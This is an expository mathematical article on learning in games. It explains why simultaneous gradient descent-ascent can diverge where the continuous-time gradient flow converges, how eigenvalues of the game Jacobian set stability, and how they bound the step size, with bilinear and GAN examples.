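# Discrete-time and continuous-time analysis of learning in games: how step size changes stability

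## How is learning in a game written as an update rule and as a differential equation?

Learning in games is the study of what happens when several players each keep adjusting their own choices to lower their own loss. In machine learning, a player is usually a set of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, together with a loss function that measures how badly those numbers do. The standard way to adjust them is gradient descent, which computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and takes a short step in the opposite direction. Most neural networks learn this way, with a single player. With two or more players, each player's step changes the loss that the others face, and their joint motion can look quite unlike a descent.

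The best-known example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which a generator produces fake images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, describe the pair with one function that the generator tries to minimise and the discriminator tries to maximise. Adversarial training is also a min-max problem, in which a model learns on inputs that an opponent has altered to raise the model's loss. It is a form of robust optimisation, which Lu (2020) lists among the uses of min-max problems in *An O(sʳ)-Resolution ODE Framework for Understanding Discrete-Time Algorithms*. Multi-agent learning is more general, since the agents' losses need not be equal or opposite. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, put several kinds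 of multi-agent learning, including multi-agent reinforcement learning, in the same framework as GANs.

### Players, losses and equilibria

*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) defines a differentiable game as a set of players, each with a parameter vector and a loss. Each loss may depend on every player's parameters and must have continuous second derivatives. The losses need not be convex (bowl-shaped), which matters because neural network losses are not.

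Two players are enough to show most of the difficulties. Let the first control x and the second control y, with losses ℓ₁(x, y) and ℓ₂(x, y), and write z = (x, y) for the joint position. In a min-max game, also known as a zero-sum game, a single payoff f serves both: ℓ₁ = f and ℓ₂ = −f, so the first player minimises f and the second maximises it. The game vector field F stacks each player's gradient of its own loss:

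F(z) = (∇ₓℓ₁, ∇ᵧℓ₂), which in a min-max game is (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf).

F leaves out how ℓ₁ changes with y because the first player doesn't control y. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) argues for studying this field rather than a loss surface for GANs, because there is no single surface on which both players go downhill.

A fixed point is a position z\* with F(z\*) = 0, so each player's gradient is zero there. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its own loss by a small change while the other stays put. Mazumdar and colleagues note that every local Nash equilibrium is a fixed point. The converse is false. In a small example from Letcher and colleagues, the losses are ℓ₁ = x³ + xy and ℓ₂ = −xy. F is zero at the origin, but with y held at 0 the first player's loss is x³, which it can lower by making x slightly negative. A second-derivative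 condition excludes such cases. If F(z\*) = 0 and each player's loss curves strictly upwards in that player's own parameters, the point is a differential Nash equilibrium, and hence a local Nash equilibrium.

The Nash condition can also be misleading because it tests only one player at a time. Suppose both players have the same loss, xy. At the origin, neither can reduce the loss alone, since it stays at zero when only one of them moves. But if x rises and y falls together, the loss becomes negative. So a Nash equilibrium is not necessarily where learning ends up, which depends on the learning rule.

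### From the update to the flow

The simplest learning rule for a min-max game is simultaneous gradient descent-ascent (GDA). Both players compute their gradients at the current position, and then both move:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇ₓf(xₖ, yₖ)

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + η∇ᵧf(xₖ, yₖ)

or, in one line, zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ). The positive number η is the step size (machine-learning papers often say "learning rate"). The scheme is old: Xue and Bailey (2026), in *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent*, trace it to the saddle-point methods of Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa.

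To get a differential equation out of this, rearrange the update as (zₖ₊₁ − zₖ)/η = −F(zₖ), and let each update take an amount η of time, so that k updates take t = kη. As η goes to zero, the left-hand side becomes a rate of change, and the updates turn into the gradient flow

dz/dt = −F(z).

The GDA update can also be derived from the flow. Over a time η, the exact solution of the flow changes by minus the integral of F along its path. If F is held at its starting value for that time, the integral becomes ηF(zₖ), which gives the GDA update. This is Euler's method, the most basic numerical method for solving differential equations, which repeatedly finds the slope at the current point and follows it in a straight line for a short time. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger interpret GAN training this way in *The Numerics of GANs* (2017).

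The gap between a GDA update and the flow depends on the step size η. For f = xy, we have F = (y, −x), and the flow from (1, 0) moves around a circle, reaching (cos t, sin t) at time t. With η = 0.1, one GDA update lands on (1, 0.1), while the flow at time 0.1 is at about (0.9950, 0.0998), a gap of roughly 0.005. With η = 0.01, the gap is roughly 0.00005, which is a hundred times smaller. In general, the error of one Euler step is proportional to η². Covering a fixed length of time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the accumulated error is proportional to η.

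The error bound is useful over a fixed length of time, but it can't establish whether an equilibrium attracts. That depends on what happens as time goes to infinity, and the bound's constant generally grows with the length of time. In *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021) call the difference between the flow and the updates discretisation drift. They observe that much of the theory of differentiable games analyses the flow, whereas practitioners train with the updates.

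### The game Jacobian and its two parts

Near a fixed point, F is approximately linear: F(z) ≈ M(z − z\*), where M is the game Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F at z\*. For a min-max game it has four blocks:

```
M = [  ∇²xx f     ∇²xy f ]
    [ −∇²yx f    −∇²yy f ]
```

The top-left block holds the curvature of f in x, which is how the first player's gradient changes when that player moves. The bottom-right block holds the same for the second player, with a minus sign because that player's loss is −f. The other two blocks hold the mixed derivatives, which measure how much one player's move changes the other's gradient. These two blocks contain the same numbers with opposite signs, again because the second player's loss is −f.

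Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric one, S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and A = (M − Mᵀ)/2, where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns swapped. For a min-max game the split falls neatly along the blocks:

```
S = [ ∇²xx f      0     ]      A = [    0       ∇²xy f ]
    [   0      −∇²yy f  ]          [ −∇²yx f      0    ]
```

Wang and Chizat, in *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games*, interpret S as the potential part, a quadratic function for each player to descend on its own, and A as the interaction part, which contains all of the interaction between the players. At a local Nash equilibrium, both quadratics curve upwards or are flat, so S has no negative eigenvalues. The label "interaction part" fits less well outside min-max games. For example, when both players share the loss xy, the mixed derivatives have the same sign, so M is symmetric and S contains all of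 the interaction.

The split appeared for differentiable games in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018). Letcher and colleagues use it to classify games. Potential games have A = 0 everywhere, and Hamiltonian games have S = 0 everywhere. Not every game is a potential game plus a Hamiltonian game. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) explains that one can split the matrix at each point, but in general no potential game and Hamiltonian game have vector fields that add up to F. The split also depends on the coordinates. Rotating the axes preserves it, but stretching one axis can put a symmetric part into a matrix that had none. Neither operation changes the eigenvalues of M at a fixed point, which is one reason to prefer them to the split.

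### Eigenvalues as pull and rotation

Near the fixed point z\*, the displacement u = z − z\* approximately follows du/dt = −Mu. An eigenvector of M is a nonzero vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. A displacement that starts along v evolves as e^(−λt)v. If λ is real, the displacement stays on the same line, shrinking if λ is positive and growing if λ is negative. If λ = p + iq is complex, then e^(−λt) = e^(−pt)e^(−iqt). The real part p determines whether the displacement shrinks (p positive) or grows (p negative), and the imaginary part q rotates it around the fixed point at q radians per unit of time. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs p ± iq, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the displacement rotates.

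Wang and Chizat relate this to S and A with a short calculation. Let v be an eigenvector of M with length one and eigenvalue λ, and let v\* be its conjugate transpose. Then λ = v\*Mv = v\*Sv + v\*Av. The first term is always real and the second purely imaginary, so the pull comes entirely from S and the rotation entirely from A. But v depends on S and A together, so one cannot get the eigenvalues of M by working out those of S and A separately.

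The case of two players with one number each makes the catch visible. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, work it out in full. If the players' own curvatures are q and r, and the mixed derivative is b, then in a min-max game

λ = (q + r)/2 ± √( ((q − r)/2)² − b² ).

When q and r differ by 2|b| or more, the expression under the root is nonnegative, so both eigenvalues are real. The players still interact, but the flow does not spiral.

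In ordinary minimisation there is a single loss E, the vector field is F = ∇E, and M is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of E. The order of differentiation does not matter, so the Hessian is symmetric, A is zero and every eigenvalue is real. The loss also falls along the flow, at the rate dE/dt = −‖∇E‖², so a path cannot return to a point it has left. Mazumdar and colleagues stress that games lack this guarantee. Each component of F is a gradient, but F as a whole is in general not the gradient of any function, and closed orbits become possible. Strictly, then, "gradient flow" is a misnomer for games, though Lu and others use the term.

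### Two running examples

The first example is f = xy, with x and y single numbers. Its Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). S is zero and the eigenvalues are ±i, so the motion rotates at one radian per unit of time with no pull toward the equilibrium. A game with payoff x·By for some matrix B is called bilinear, and this is the smallest one. In a larger bilinear game with a square, invertible B, each singular value σ of B (a factor by which B stretches some direction) gives a pair of eigenvalues ±iσ.

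Solving a system of linear equations gives the equilibrium of such a game, so no iterative method is needed. Xue and Bailey concede this but defend the game as a test case because it isolates the dynamics of a learning rule, and because games played with probabilities, like rock-paper-scissors, often reduce to it near an equilibrium once one knows which strategies have positive weight.

The second example adds equal curvature for both players: f = (a/2)x² + bxy − (a/2)y², with a > 0. Then F = (ax + by, −bx + ay), and M has rows (a, b) and (−b, a). S is a times the identity matrix, and the eigenvalues are a ± ib. Because a sets the pull and b sets the rotation independently, this game is convenient for trying out step sizes. With a = 1 and b = 2, the case Lu plots next to f = xy, the flow shrinks every displacement to about 37% of its length in one unit of time and turns it through two radians,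 or about 115 degrees.

### Signs and symbols

Here F is built from losses and the flow follows −F, so eigenvalues of M with positive real part mean a pull inwards. Many papers use the opposite sign. Mescheder and colleagues have players maximise utilities, so the update adds the vector field, and negative real parts mean a pull inwards. Huang and colleagues use the same convention, with the field (−∇L, +∇L) for generator and discriminator. Multiplying the matrix and its eigenvalues by −1 converts between the two conventions. A reader who forgets to do this will reverse the conclusions about stability.

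| Work | Jacobian | Step size | Real part that means pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | ∇F | s | positive |
| Mazumdar and colleagues | Dω | γ | positive |
| Wang and Chizat | M | η | positive |
| Mescheder and colleagues | v′ | h | negative |
| Chasnov and colleagues | J = −Dg | γ | negative |
| Rosca and colleagues | J | αh and λh | negative |

Some authors also call M the "game Hessian", although it is usually not symmetric.

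### Why researchers work with the flow

The main reason to write learning as a differential equation is that it is easier to analyze than the update rule. Along the flow, the chain rule gives the rate of change of any quantity in one line. For f = xy, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. This quantity is conserved, like energy in mechanics, so we know the flow runs in circles without solving the equation. Letcher and colleagues show that every Hamiltonian game conserves ½‖F‖² in this way. In the second example, the same calculation gives −2a(x² + y²), so the squared distance falls along every path. A quantity that decreases everywhere except at the fixed point is called a Lyapunov function, and finding one is a standard way to prove that a flow converges to that point. For a discrete update, the same calculation has an extra term in η², which complicates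 the analysis.

Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, similarly attributes the popularity of continuous time to easier proofs and the ready-made tools of differential equation theory. Lu adds that those tools can give a better intuition for what an algorithm does.

The differential equation does not contain η. Multiplying F by a constant makes the flow trace the same curve faster or slower, so a change of time unit absorbs any step size. *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (2026) says this makes continuous-time analysis simple but also limits it, since an analysis without a scale cannot specify how η should relate to the curvature of the game.

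## Which test decides stability in continuous time, which in discrete time, and why only locally?

Take f = xy again, whose only equilibrium is the origin. The gradient flow circles it at a constant distance. One update of simultaneous GDA takes (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). When one squares the new coordinates and adds them, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

xₖ₊₁² + yₖ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₖ² + yₖ²).

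Each update therefore multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²), which is above 1 for every positive step size η, so the iterates spiral outwards. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, use this calculation to show that a min-max game can have an equilibrium that repels GDA at every η. At any point, the flow is tangent to the circle through that point. An Euler step follows that tangent in a straight line, so it lands outside the circle.

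Giving the players different constant steps doesn't make the updates converge. If x moves with step α and y with step β, the update matrix has determinant 1 + αβ, as Shugart and Altschuler (2025) show in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*. The determinant is the factor by which the matrix scales areas, so a small patch of starting points grows at every update and cannot shrink to a point. They extend the result to every bilinear game x·By with B ≠ 0, because the singular value decomposition of B splits such a game into independent copies of the small one, each scaled by a singular value σ. With a shared step η, each copy expands by √(1 + η²σ²) per update, so the directions in which the players interact most strongly diverge fastest.

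Similar behavior occurs even when the payoff is not exactly bilinear. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies the Dirac-GAN, a GAN with only two parameters. All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its output at a single point θ, and the discriminator is a line through the origin with slope ψ. Up to a constant, the payoff is g(θψ) for a fixed function g whose slope is never zero. The flow again preserves θ² + ψ², while a GDA update multiplies it by 1 + η²g′(θψ)², which varies with θψ but is always above 1. Huang and colleagues find the same vector field for a newer GAN loss and conclude that, without an added penalty, training "runs in circles and never converges". This describes the flow, but simultaneous updates with any finite step size spiral outward.

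### Two limits that give opposite answers

The spiral is consistent with the error bound for Euler's method over a fixed time. A flow time T takes T/η updates, during which the distance from the origin grows by the factor

(1 + η²)^(T/(2η)) ≈ e^(ηT/2).

| η | Updates in time 10 | Growth by time 10 | Growth by time 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.64 | about 4 × 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 148 |
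| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1.005 | 1.65 |

As η goes to zero with T fixed, the factor tends to 1 and GDA agrees with the flow. But whether an equilibrium attracts GDA depends on what happens as T goes to infinity with η fixed, and in that limit the factor tends to infinity for any η.

A smaller step delays the divergence. The distance doubles about every 13,900 updates with η = 0.01 and about every 1.4 million with η = 0.001. Ten thousand updates at the smaller step would look like a circle when plotted.

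### The two tests

To make "attracts" precise, the 2018 paper by Mescheder and colleagues uses the three standard definitions of stability. A fixed point is stable if iterates that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes. It is asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. It is exponentially stable if, for all nearby starts, the distance after k updates is at most C·rᵏ times the starting distance, for some constant C and some r below 1. Optimisation papers call this "linear convergence" because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. For the flow, e^(−ct) with c > 0 replaces rᵏ.

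The fixed point is exponentially stable under the flow exactly when every eigenvalue of the game Jacobian M has positive real part. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, take this test from Khalil's textbook on nonlinear systems.

A fixed point of the updates is exponentially stable exactly when the spectral radius of the update Jacobian J is below 1. Chasnov and colleagues state this equivalence for gradient play, but it holds for any smooth update rule, with that rule's own J. Researchers also use the test outside gradient methods. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) uses it to prove its stability results for players who adjust probabilities over a finite list of moves.

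When each player controls one number, the stability tests don't require computing eigenvalues. The flow passes if the trace and determinant of M are both positive, a condition that Chasnov and colleagues use throughout their study of such games. The updates pass if the determinant of J is below 1 and the absolute value of its trace is below 1 plus the determinant. For f = xy, M has determinant 1 but trace 0, so the flow is on the boundary and does not pass. J has determinant 1 + η², which is above 1 for any step size η, so GDA is unstable.

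For simultaneous GDA the two tests are closely related. Since J = I − ηM, each eigenvalue λ of M gives a multiplier 1 − ηλ with the same eigenvector. Over a time η, the flow multiplies a displacement along that eigenvector by e^(−ηλ). The GDA multiplier is the first two terms of the power series for e^(−ηλ), so the two are close for small η, but one can lie inside the unit circle while the other lies outside. The second running example, with a = 1 and b = 2, has λ = 1 ± 2i. At η = 0.1 the flow multiplies the size of a displacement by 0.905 per step, and GDA multiplies it by 0.922. At η = 0.5 the factors are 0.607 for the flow and 1.118 for GDA, so the same equilibrium attracts the flow and repels GDA.

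The two tests can disagree in only one direction, because an equilibrium that attracts simultaneous GDA exponentially also attracts the flow exponentially. If |1 − ηλ| < 1, then ηλ lies in the disc of radius 1 around the point 1, which is entirely in the right half-plane, so λ has positive real part. Conversely, Mescheder and colleagues showed in 2017 that if every λ has positive real part, then GDA converges locally for all small enough η. Fiez and Ratliff remark that this argument alone does not show how to choose the step size or how fast the updates converge. The eigenvalues do give an exact limit on the step size, which the next section derives.

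### Why the tests are right for a linear system

Suppose first that the update is exactly linear, so that the displacement obeys uₖ₊₁ = Juₖ and hence uₖ = Jᵏu₀. If J has a full set of eigenvectors, write u₀ as a combination of them. Each update multiplies the component along an eigenvector by its multiplier μ, so after k updates it has been scaled by μᵏ, whose size is |μ|ᵏ. All components vanish if every |μ| is below 1. If some |μ| is 1 or more, a start along its eigenvector never shrinks to zero. (When μ is complex, the real part of the eigenvector serves as the start.)

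The same argument works for the continuous-time flow, with e^(−λt) in place of μᵏ, and there stability depends only on the sign of p, the real part of λ. In discrete time the imaginary part q matters too, because |1 − ηλ|² = (1 − ηp)² + η²q². The term η²q² pushes the iterates outward, and for f = xy, where p = 0, it is the only term that changes their distance from the equilibrium.

Some matrices lack a full set of eigenvectors, and their powers contain terms such as k·μᵏ⁻¹. When |μ| < 1, the geometric factor eventually shrinks faster than any power of k grows, so these terms also go to zero and the test still holds. They can take many steps to become small, which matters below.

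For linear updates, the stability test applies globally. Shugart and Altschuler recall that a fixed linear update converges from every starting point if and only if its spectral radius is below 1. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019) likewise strengthens its local convergence theorem when the Jacobian is constant.

### From the linear part to the whole update

Most games are not linear, so the proof must show that the nonlinear part of the update does not destroy stability near the fixed point. The result for discrete updates is known as Ostrowski's theorem. *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) refers to Ortega and Rheinboldt's 1970 textbook for the full proof. The outline of the proof has two steps.

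Let T be the update, with T(z\*) = z\*, and let u = z − z\*. Taylor expansion gives

T(z\* + u) − z\* = Ju + r(u),

where the remainder r(u) becomes negligible compared with u as u goes to zero. If J shrank every vector by a fixed factor, the proof would be nearly over. But a spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee that J shrinks ordinary lengths at each step, so the first step is to measure length differently. Pick a number γ between the spectral radius and 1, and define

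|u| = the largest value of ‖Jᵏu‖/γᵏ over k = 0, 1, 2, …

This norm measures a displacement by the largest size it reaches under repeated application of J, with each size weighted by the number of steps taken to reach it. The maximum is finite because ‖Jᵏu‖ shrinks faster than γᵏ. Applying J once shifts every term forward by one place, which gives |Ju| ≤ γ|u|, so the linear part contracts at every step in the new norm. *Flux-Matched Poisson Iteration for Generated Jacobian Equations* (2026) builds its norm this way for an unrelated problem, while Mescheder and colleagues take the existence of a suitable norm from a textbook by Bertsekas.

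The second step bounds the remainder. Choose c > 0 small enough that γ + c < 1. Since r(u) is negligible compared with u near zero, there is a radius δ such that |r(u)| ≤ c|u| whenever |u| ≤ δ. Inside that ball,

|uₖ₊₁| ≤ |Juₖ| + |r(uₖ)| ≤ (γ + c)|uₖ|.

The new displacement is shorter than the old one, so it is still inside the ball and the bound applies again. By induction, |uₖ| ≤ (γ + c)ᵏ|u₀|, which goes to zero. Converting back to ordinary length only multiplies the bound by a constant C. Since γ can be arbitrarily close to the spectral radius and c arbitrarily small, the spectral radius also gives the eventual speed of convergence. *Inverse Iterations for Phase-Invariant Nonlinear Eigenvalue Problems* (2026) adds that this rate is sharp, meaning that no smaller rate holds for all sufficiently close starting points.

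The proof for the flow is similar. Fiez and Ratliff quote a theorem that the eigenvalue condition on M holds exactly when there is a symmetric positive definite matrix P that makes PM + MᵀP positive definite too. Then uᵀPu is a Lyapunov function for the linear flow, because it decreases at the rate uᵀ(PM + MᵀP)u. Near the fixed point, the remainder is too small to stop this decrease.

If some multiplier is larger than 1 in absolute value, the fixed point is unstable, though a few starting points may still lead to it. For example, if the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5, a linear update converges if it starts exactly on the eigenvector for 0.5. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that when η is below 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change, the starting points from which GDA converges to an unstable fixed point form a set of zero volume.

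### What the word "local" leaves open

The proof gives a ball of starting points from which the updates converge, but J does not determine the ball's size. For example, suppose a single player chooses one number x, with loss x²/2 − cx⁴/4 and c > 0, so that the update is x − η(x − cx³). At the origin the multiplier is 1 − η for every c, so the test gives the same result and the same local convergence rate whatever c is. But the points x = ±1/√c are also fixed, and for η below 1 every start between them converges to the origin while every start beyond them diverges. The basin of attraction therefore reaches out to 1 when c = 1, but only to 0.01 when c = 10,000.

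Estimating the basin of attraction requires a bound on the remainder, which means knowing how fast the Jacobian changes away from z\*. Nobody has a useful bound of this kind for large neural networks, so a spectral radius below 1 at an equilibrium is no evidence that training from a random start will reach it.

The test also gives no information about behaviour away from the fixed point, where there may be other attractors, cycles or chaos. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies games in which each player's parameters pass through nonlinear functions before entering a bilinear payoff. With S-shaped functions and suitable starting points, a certain quantity never decreases under the discrete updates, so they cannot converge to the equilibrium unless they start there. For some other choices of functions and step size, a set of starting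 points with positive volume leads to fixed points that are not equilibria of the underlying bilinear game.

An attracting point need not be a good outcome for the players. Daskalakis and Panageas give the example f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy. The eigenvalues of M at the origin are 0.55 and 0.2, so the flow converges there, and so does GDA with small steps. Yet the first player, who wants f to be small, is at a maximum of f in x and would gain by moving either way. The interaction with the second player keeps x there. Games with partly shared interests can also have Nash equilibria that repel. In one example from Chasnov and colleagues, each player's loss curves upwards in that player's own parameters, but the origin becomes unstable for the flow once a shared interaction coefficient exceeds 2√3. A differential Nash equilibrium of a min-max game cannot be unstable for the flow, because S has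 only positive eigenvalues there and the real part of every λ is v\*Sv.

### When the radius is exactly 1

The proof requires γ and c to fit between the spectral radius and 1, which is impossible when the radius is 1. In that case, the terms that the linearisation drops can make the fixed point stable or unstable. For example, for a single player with loss x⁴/4 or −x⁴/4, the updates are x − ηx³ and x + ηx³. Both have multiplier 1 at the origin, but the first converges to it from small enough starts and the second moves away. A linear update with radius 1 may also rotate forever, or it may grow, as with the matrix whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose kth power has k in the top-right corner. Daskalakis and Panageas call a fixed point "linearly stable" when the radius is at most 1, so the term covers that last matrix even though its powers grow.

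Mescheder and colleagues add that convergence in the borderline case is generally slower than geometric. For example, the update x − ηx³ with η = 0.1 takes about 50,000 steps to get from 1 to 0.01, while multiplying x by 0.9 at each step takes 44.

The linear test is inconclusive in different cases for the flow and for discrete updates. Fiez and Ratliff cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which the flow's paths near a fixed point can be continuously deformed into those of its linearisation if no eigenvalue has zero real part. The version for discrete updates requires instead that no multiplier lies on the unit circle. For example, adding fourth-power terms to the bilinear game gives f = xy + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4. M is the same as for f = xy, with eigenvalues ±i, so the linear test for the flow is inconclusive. The fourth-power terms make x² + y² change at the rate −2(x⁴ + y⁴), so the flow converges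 to the origin from everywhere. For GDA the multipliers are 1 ± iη, whose absolute value exceeds 1, so the origin repels nearby iterates and GDA does not converge to it at any constant step size. Averaging this repulsion and the inward pull of the fourth-power terms over one turn suggests that the iterates settle at a distance of about √(2η/3) from the origin, which is 0.26 for η = 0.1 and 0.08 for η = 0.01.

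### Spectral radius and matrix norm

The spectral radius describes what happens after many updates. The matrix norm is the largest factor by which a single linearised update can multiply the length of a displacement, and it is never smaller than the radius. In ordinary minimisation J is symmetric and the two are equal, so a radius below 1 means that the linearised updates get closer to the fixed point at every step. They are also equal in the second running example, because its J is a rotation times a number. In general games, the norm can be much larger than the radius.

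Let J have rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the spectral radius is 0.9, while the norm is about 10.1. The powers are

```
J^k = [ 0.9^k    10k · 0.9^(k−1) ]
      [   0           0.9^k      ]
```

The corner entry starts at 10, climbs to about 38.7 at the ninth and tenth powers, and does not fall below 1 until the sixty-third. This temporary increase is called transient growth. The 2017 paper by Mescheder and colleagues bounds the error after k updates by a constant times ρᵏ, where ρ is the spectral radius. That bound fails here because the corner entry exceeds any constant times 0.9ᵏ once k is large. Their 2018 paper avoids the problem by defining the rate as the infimum of the factors for which such a bound holds, and here it holds for any factor above 0.9.

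This J arises from simultaneous gradient steps with η = 0.1 when the losses are ℓ₁ = x²/2 − 100xy and ℓ₂ = y²/2. The second player heads for zero regardless, and the first chases a target one hundred times as far out as the second player's position. Now add the term −(5/2)x⁴ to ℓ₁. This leaves J unchanged, and the updates become

xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + 10yₖ + xₖ³, yₖ₊₁ = 0.9yₖ.

With y at 0, the first player returns to the origin from any start within about 0.316. From x = 0 and y = 0.01, however, the linear part raises x towards 0.39, the cubic term dominates before x gets there, and by the tenth update x is above 2 and still growing. From x = 0 and y = 0.005, the iterates stay bounded and return to the origin. The spectral radius at the origin is 0.9, so the theorem still holds, but the neighbourhood in which it guarantees convergence is small in the direction that J amplifies.

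Min-max games are better behaved at a differential Nash equilibrium under the linearised flow, because the squared length of the displacement u changes at the rate −2uᵀSu and so always falls. Discrete updates can still overshoot and lengthen u. For example, if M has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1), so that only the second player has curvature, GDA with η = 0.1 has spectral radius 0.954, but the first update from (1, 0) lengthens u by half a percent.

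A norm below 1 is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The norm has one advantage over the spectral radius when the update changes from step to step, which is that a product of matrices with norms below 1 also has norm below 1. This can fail for the spectral radius. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) both have spectral radius 0, but their product has spectral radius 4. Shugart and Altschuler exploit the reverse effect by pairing updates that each stretch some direction but whose product contracts. The radius test as stated applies to one fixed update repeated at every step, so for a repeating cycle of updates, one must apply it to the product over the whole cycle.

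## How large may the step be, given the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian?

Under simultaneous GDA, each eigenvalue λ = p + iq of the game Jacobian M has to give a multiplier 1 − ηλ below 1 in absolute value. Expanding the square gives

|1 − ηλ|² = 1 − 2ηp + η²|λ|².

The term −2ηp is the pull towards the fixed point, and η²|λ|² is the outward push of a finite step. For small η the pull is larger, provided that p is positive. The two terms cancel when η|λ|² = 2p, so the multiplier is below 1 in absolute value exactly when

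η < 2p/|λ|² = 2 Re λ/|λ|².

This inequality must hold for every eigenvalue of M, so the limit on the step is the smallest value of 2 Re λ/|λ|² among them.

For a real positive eigenvalue λ, the limit is 2/λ. In ordinary minimisation all eigenvalues are real, so the step must be below 2 divided by the largest curvature. For a purely imaginary eigenvalue, as in f = xy, the limit is zero, so no step size is permitted. For the second running example, with eigenvalues a ± ib, the limit is 2a/(a² + b²). With a = 1 and b = 2 this is 0.4, which is why GDA converged at η = 0.1 and diverged at η = 0.5.

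When each player controls one number and the eigenvalues are complex, the step size limit is the trace of M divided by its determinant. This is because the trace is the sum of the two eigenvalues, 2p, and the determinant is their product, |λ|². In a min-max game where the players' own curvatures are c₁ and c₂ and the mixed derivative is b, the limit is (c₁ + c₂)/(c₁c₂ + b²). If the second player has no curvature, the limit is c₁/b².

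### The circle that must contain the eigenvalues

Dividing |1 − ηλ| < 1 by η gives |λ − 1/η| < 1/η, so every eigenvalue must lie inside the circle of radius 1/η centred at 1/η in the complex plane. The interior of this circle is, up to scaling and a change of sign, the stability region of Euler's method.

Every such circle touches the imaginary axis at the origin. A smaller η gives a larger circle, which contains all the circles for larger steps, so every positive step size below the limit works. As η goes to zero, the circles grow to cover the whole right half-plane, but none of them encloses a point on the imaginary axis.

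The circles also show why GDA can fail to stabilise a point that the flow stabilises, but not the reverse. When all eigenvalues have positive real part, a small enough η gives a circle that contains them all, so GDA converges locally. A nonzero eigenvalue with zero or negative real part is outside every circle, so GDA cannot stabilise the point at any step size. A zero eigenvalue gives the borderline multiplier 1.

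But how small the step must be depends on the game. For any fixed η, the eigenvalues 0.1 ± ib are outside the circle once b is large enough, so some game has an equilibrium that attracts the flow but repels GDA at that step size. A proof that the flow converges guarantees that some step size works, but that step size may be too small to be practical.

### Two games with the same flow rate

For a single complex pair, the multiplier's squared absolute value, 1 − 2ηp + η²|λ|², is smallest at η = p/|λ|², half the limit. The absolute value there is |q|/|λ| = |sin ψ|, where ψ is the angle between λ and the positive real axis. As η grows from zero, the multiplier moves in a straight line from 1, passes closest to the origin at this step size, and then moves away until it crosses the unit circle.

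In the second running example with a = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.1 ± i when the interaction strength b is 1, and 0.1 ± 10i when b is 10. The flow shrinks displacements like e^(−0.1t) in both games, so the distance to the equilibrium falls by a factor of ten in about 23 units of time. For GDA to converge, the step size must be below 0.2/1.01 ≈ 0.198 when b = 1 and below 0.2/100.01 ≈ 0.002 when b = 10.

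| Eigenvalues | Limit on η | Best η | Multiplier's absolute value at best η | Updates for a tenfold approach | Flow time for the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| 1 ± 2i | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.894 | 21 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 ± i | 0.198 | 0.099 | 0.99504 | about 460 | 23 |
| 0.1 ± 10i | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.99995 | about 46,000 | 23 |

When the interaction is ten times stronger, GDA needs a hundred times as many updates, but the flow needs no extra time. Even at its best step size, GDA takes about twice as much time as the flow in these two games, counting each update as η units of time. This is because the best step size is half the stability limit, where the outward term cancels half of the pull toward equilibrium.

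When q is much larger than p, getting ten times closer to the equilibrium takes about 4.6(q/p)² updates at the best step size. Rescaling the losses does not reduce this number, because multiplying both losses by a constant multiplies every eigenvalue by that constant and divides the permitted step by it, so the multipliers stay the same. For example, the eigenvalues 0.01 ± i allow steps up to 0.02, ten times the limit for 0.1 ± 10i, but both pairs need about 46,000 updates.

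Mescheder and colleagues brought this point into machine learning in 2017. They wrote the limit, in the notation used here, as

η < (1/p) · 2/(1 + (q/p)²),

and drew attention to two causes of failure in GAN training: eigenvalues with zero real part, and eigenvalues whose imaginary part is large compared with the real part. The first rules out every step. The second permits only steps so small that most multipliers end up very close to 1, which makes convergence slow. Mescheder and colleagues also found eigenvalues near the imaginary axis in a small trained GAN, and proposed a method, consensus optimisation, that moves them away from it.

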